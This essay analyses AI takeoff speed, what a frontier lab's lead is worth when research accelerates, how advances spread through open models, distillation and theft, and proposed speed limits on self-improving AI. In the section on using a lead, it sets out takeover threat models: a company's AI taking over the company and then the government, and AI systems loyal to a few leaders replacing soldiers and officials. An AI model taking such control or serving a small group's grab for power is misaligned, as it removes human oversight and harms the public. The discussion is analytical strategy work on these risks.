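Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, has tried to model the speed of an AI takeoff. In his 2023 model, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

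In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth asked what would happen if AI took over AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. The answer depends mostly on a number they call r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. More efficient software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, so progress feeds back into research. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes

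2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2 that is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last and progress accelerates. With r = 0.8 it is 1.19, and progress slows down even though machines are doing all the work. The threshold is one, as it was in Fermi's reactor.

Nobody has observed full automation of AI research, so estimates of its effects are careful guesses. Davidson and Eth thought r was probably a little above one, with wide uncertainty on both sides. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

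The early part of the process is now visible, however. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and reported that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Training compute had not been growing any faster, so it can't explain the change. METR thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as saying it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

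Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number for themselves. Those using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People probably overrate how much a tool helps them, and the 1.9 covers a whole year while the 12 describes only the latest model. But the two figures could also both be right. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half alone, the whole would go

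1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. The next question would be whether AI can speed up the other half as well. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the investigation.

In May, before METR's report, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gave a reason for caution. Anthropic had been lagging on Epoch AI's index, so it may have been catching up. Todd also suggested that Anthropic might have spent an unusual amount on one round of training, but METR's finding about compute makes this less likely.

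### What a three-month lead is worth

A three-month lead can mean either that the second lab will reach the leader's present position in three months, or that the leader knows three months' worth of things the second lab doesn't. These are equivalent when research moves at a constant pace, but not when it speeds up.

Take a leader three months ahead, and let research at every lab run ten times faster than today. If each lab relies on its own discoveries, the second lab still arrives three months later, but by then the leader has made

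3 × 10 = 30

months of progress at today's pace. Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 30 months is 35 points. Subtracting that from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 gives 139, about the level of the best models in late 2024. The rival would be competing with something like a 2024 model against a 2026 one, despite being only three months behind. At the 1.9 times that METR measured, the same lead is worth a little under six months.

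Kokotajlo's original argument relied on a lead of this kind lasting through the takeoff. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused the two meanings. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This corresponds to labs that depend on their own work. If a strong wind instead provides 90% of the push on both cars, the distance hardly grows, and the second car covers it in less and less time.

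Research that everyone can use does not add to the leader's advantage. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at today's pace, provided the leader kept all its discoveries to itself. If only a tenth of its progress comes from discoveries it makes and keeps to itself, its advantage is worth three months, the same as before the speed-up, and a rival moving at ten times today's pace can cover that in nine days.

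Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that a force automatically works against any leader who produces only a small share of the world's progress. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage, though the 30% figure was a judgement he didn't derive.

Secrets also get out gradually. Say that rivals would need three months to rediscover any given advance but can copy some advances sooner. The leader's advantage, in months of progress at today's pace, is then

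s × [3 × (1 − c) + d × c],

where s is how many times faster research has become, c is the share of advances that rivals copy, and d is how many months the copying takes.

Chips limit how much an AI could speed up research. If a quarter of a project's time is now spent waiting for experiments to finish, an AI that did everything else instantly would make the project only four times faster. For the project to become ten times faster, waiting would have to take up no more than a tenth of its time today, or the AI would have to find ways to learn the same things from smaller experiments.

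| What rivals copy | Research 10 times faster | Research 4 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 months | 12 months |
| Half, after a month | 20 months | 8 months |
| Nine-tenths, after two weeks | 7.5 months | 3 months |

Modest limits on both secrecy and speed reduce the 30 months to three. The calculation favors the copiers in one respect, because it treats each idea as useful on its own, although a lab may need several related ideas before any of them works.

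### How advances spread

The delay before rivals copy something therefore matters as much as the speed of research. Kokotajlo thought in 2019 that leaks and spying wouldn't get ten times faster just because research did, since people and institutions would work much as they do now. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but he thought a whole economy was much leakier than one AI project. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

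The lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough measure of how long advances now take to spread. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index used by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* The first closed model to reach 337 had done so 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out and grew by a day for every day without a better open model, so the figure depends a good deal on the date. At release, most of the open models Raschka tracked were two to six months behind. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, and Amazon's Ergo 175.

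Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI has estimated an average lag of three months using its own index. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Open models lag further on tests whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning open models to well-known tests, so three months is probably too low an estimate of the lag.

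If the leaders are speeding up, a lag that stays constant in days also means a growing gap in capability. If the frontier now moves twice as fast as it did two years ago, a lab three months behind today has as much progress to make up as a lab six months behind did then.

Whether a lead could become decisive depends more on how far the leader is ahead of its nearest competitor than on how far it is ahead of the best open model. The lead over the nearest competitor has been very short. Between GPT-4 and the summer of 2026, no model stayed at the top of Epoch's index for much more than three months.

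Staff who change labs take some knowledge with them, as Shazeer and Jumper presumably did when they left Google for its rivals. Hiring may spread less knowledge once AI does most of the research, because a person can remember an important idea but not the results of a hundred thousand experiments that software agents ran overnight.

Rivals can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that in July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this illicitly and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. But many powerful companies have an interest in advances spreading. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI,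 had signed it by the end of that week.

Distillation requires access to the better model, so a leader can slow it down by keeping its best work private. METR found that Anthropic had been building and using three recent models without releasing them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to cut out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo had predicted in 2019 that leading companies would "go quiet" at about this stage. The Australian AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, objects to the leading lab using its best model for its own frontier research, and suggested that everyone else should be free to use it for such research.

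A leader that keeps its model private gives up the revenue it could have earned from customers. Kokotajlo thought investors would cover the loss for about five years. That was easier to believe when an AI lab cost a billion dollars a year to run. Google could go without the revenue more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic could, which is one way search profits might protect a lead.

A rival could also steal the model. Kimi K3's files come to about 1.56 terabytes, small enough for one ordinary hard drive. If a model did a lab's research, whoever stole it would gain that research ability at once. But Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips to run a single copy, and a research effort would need a great many copies. Without a very large data centre, a thief couldn't run enough of them to do the lab's research.

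### Which of Google's assets would still count

Computing power is the asset that rivals can't copy, and it would become more important if AI did the research, because a lab's research staff would then be largely chips running models. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that once AI can do most work, the amount of AI a country can run matters roughly as much as the size of its workforce does today.

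Doubling the number of AI systems doing research wouldn't double the pace of research, because some of them would repeat each other's work. If doubling the chips makes research 40% faster, a Google with twice a rival's research chips would move at 14 times today's pace when the rival moved at ten times. Even if Google started 30 months behind, measured in progress at today's pace, it would gain four months on the rival each month and catch up in seven and a half. An advantage in chips could therefore overcome a lead in ideas, though the rival would have those seven and a half months to use its lead.

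Google may have no such advantage with its chips divided as they are now, but it could divide them differently. In the earlier invented example, where Google rented out nine units of computing power and kept six for research, taking back the nine would give its researchers 15. To do that, Google would have to break contracts or wait for them to end, and it couldn't take back TPUs it has sold. Still, it could reassign the chips it owns in an emergency, an option that companies renting chips don't have.

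Search profits would help less with buying new chips during a takeoff, because chip factories and power stations take years to build and a takeoff might last months. The outcome would depend on how many chips each company had when the takeoff began, so search profits would help Google mainly through what it spends before then. Current spending therefore matters more than profits in 2030, and Amazon is spending as much as Google.

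Search data looks like a much weaker advantage. AI research is mostly programming and experiments, where a computer can check the results, and data on which web pages people click helps little with either. The most valuable new data would be the records of a lab's own experiments, including the failures, which it needs chips to run. A web index would still be useful for looking things up, but a lab that had automated its own research could probably build a decent one, missing only the pages whose owners blocked its crawler.

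The argument from usage data is slightly stronger. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could get well ahead of open models by training continuously on feedback from users. This would favour labs with many users doing difficult work. Gemini has many users, but programmers have given more of their difficult work to Claude.

A search company's reach among users matters least in building the models, particularly if the company keeps the strongest ones internal. That reach does bring in money, and it could matter much more if the company wanted to use its lead.

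### Using the lead

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to take over the world. Whoever holds a technological lead may be too cautious or too decent to try, and a company has no army. In remarks that Kokotajlo quotes, Christiano accepted that a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could.

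Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism "and maybe some skullduggery" rather than war, probably after its own AI had taken over the company. In 2025 Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a related danger, that AI systems loyal to a few leaders could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation people have always needed to seize power.

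A search engine might help with the political route, since people rely on it to find out what is going on. In experiments published in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson showed undecided voters search results that favoured one candidate, and support for that candidate rose by 20% or more. The voters saw the results once, in a study, and many knew little about the candidates, so the effect in a real campaign would presumably be smaller. There is no good evidence that Google has tried to sway voters this way. Trying would also be risky while regulators on two continents are examining how the company ranks its results.

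### Governments

The US government has already taken Google to court over search and won. Officials would have a much stronger reason to act against a company that seemed about to gain power over the state, and they could use much faster methods than an antitrust case. They could stop chip exports, place inspectors at the company or take control of the project. But they might not notice in time, because much of the evidence about Anthropic's speed has been seen only by Anthropic and METR.

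Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed rules that would slow a leader down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. His outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), lists risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and general limits on the pace of frontier development.

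The speed limit would make a lab wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) quotes Amodei calling that delay "very substantial". Six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

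The effect of a wait on a lead is easy to calculate if we assume that each new model is worth six months of progress at today's pace and that a lab using its latest model takes a month to build the next one.

| Wait before using each new model | Time per model | Pace compared with today | Worth of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 6 times | 18 months |
| Two weeks | 1.5 months | 4 times | 12 months |
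| 60 days | 3 months | 2 times | 6 months |
| 90 days | 4 months | 1.5 times | 4.5 months |

The second lab also has to wait when it gets there, so it stays three months behind. But those three months amount to far less progress, and governments get more time to examine each model. In practice, researchers would keep working with the older model during the wait, so the actual reductions would be smaller. Trailing labs could also keep copying during the wait, which would help them.

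All this depends on a law that doesn't exist. Common Dreams reports that some safety experts consider the plan too weak, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook". A US government that thinks this way might help the leading American company get further ahead of China. The resulting advantage would belong at least partly to the government, which could demand access to the models in return for its help.

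Other countries could try to stop Google from gaining a decisive lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed close to giving that rival control over everyone else, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now runs Meta's AI unit. Computing power would do the most to make Google's lead decisive, but it would also be the easiest part of that lead to attack, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to move.
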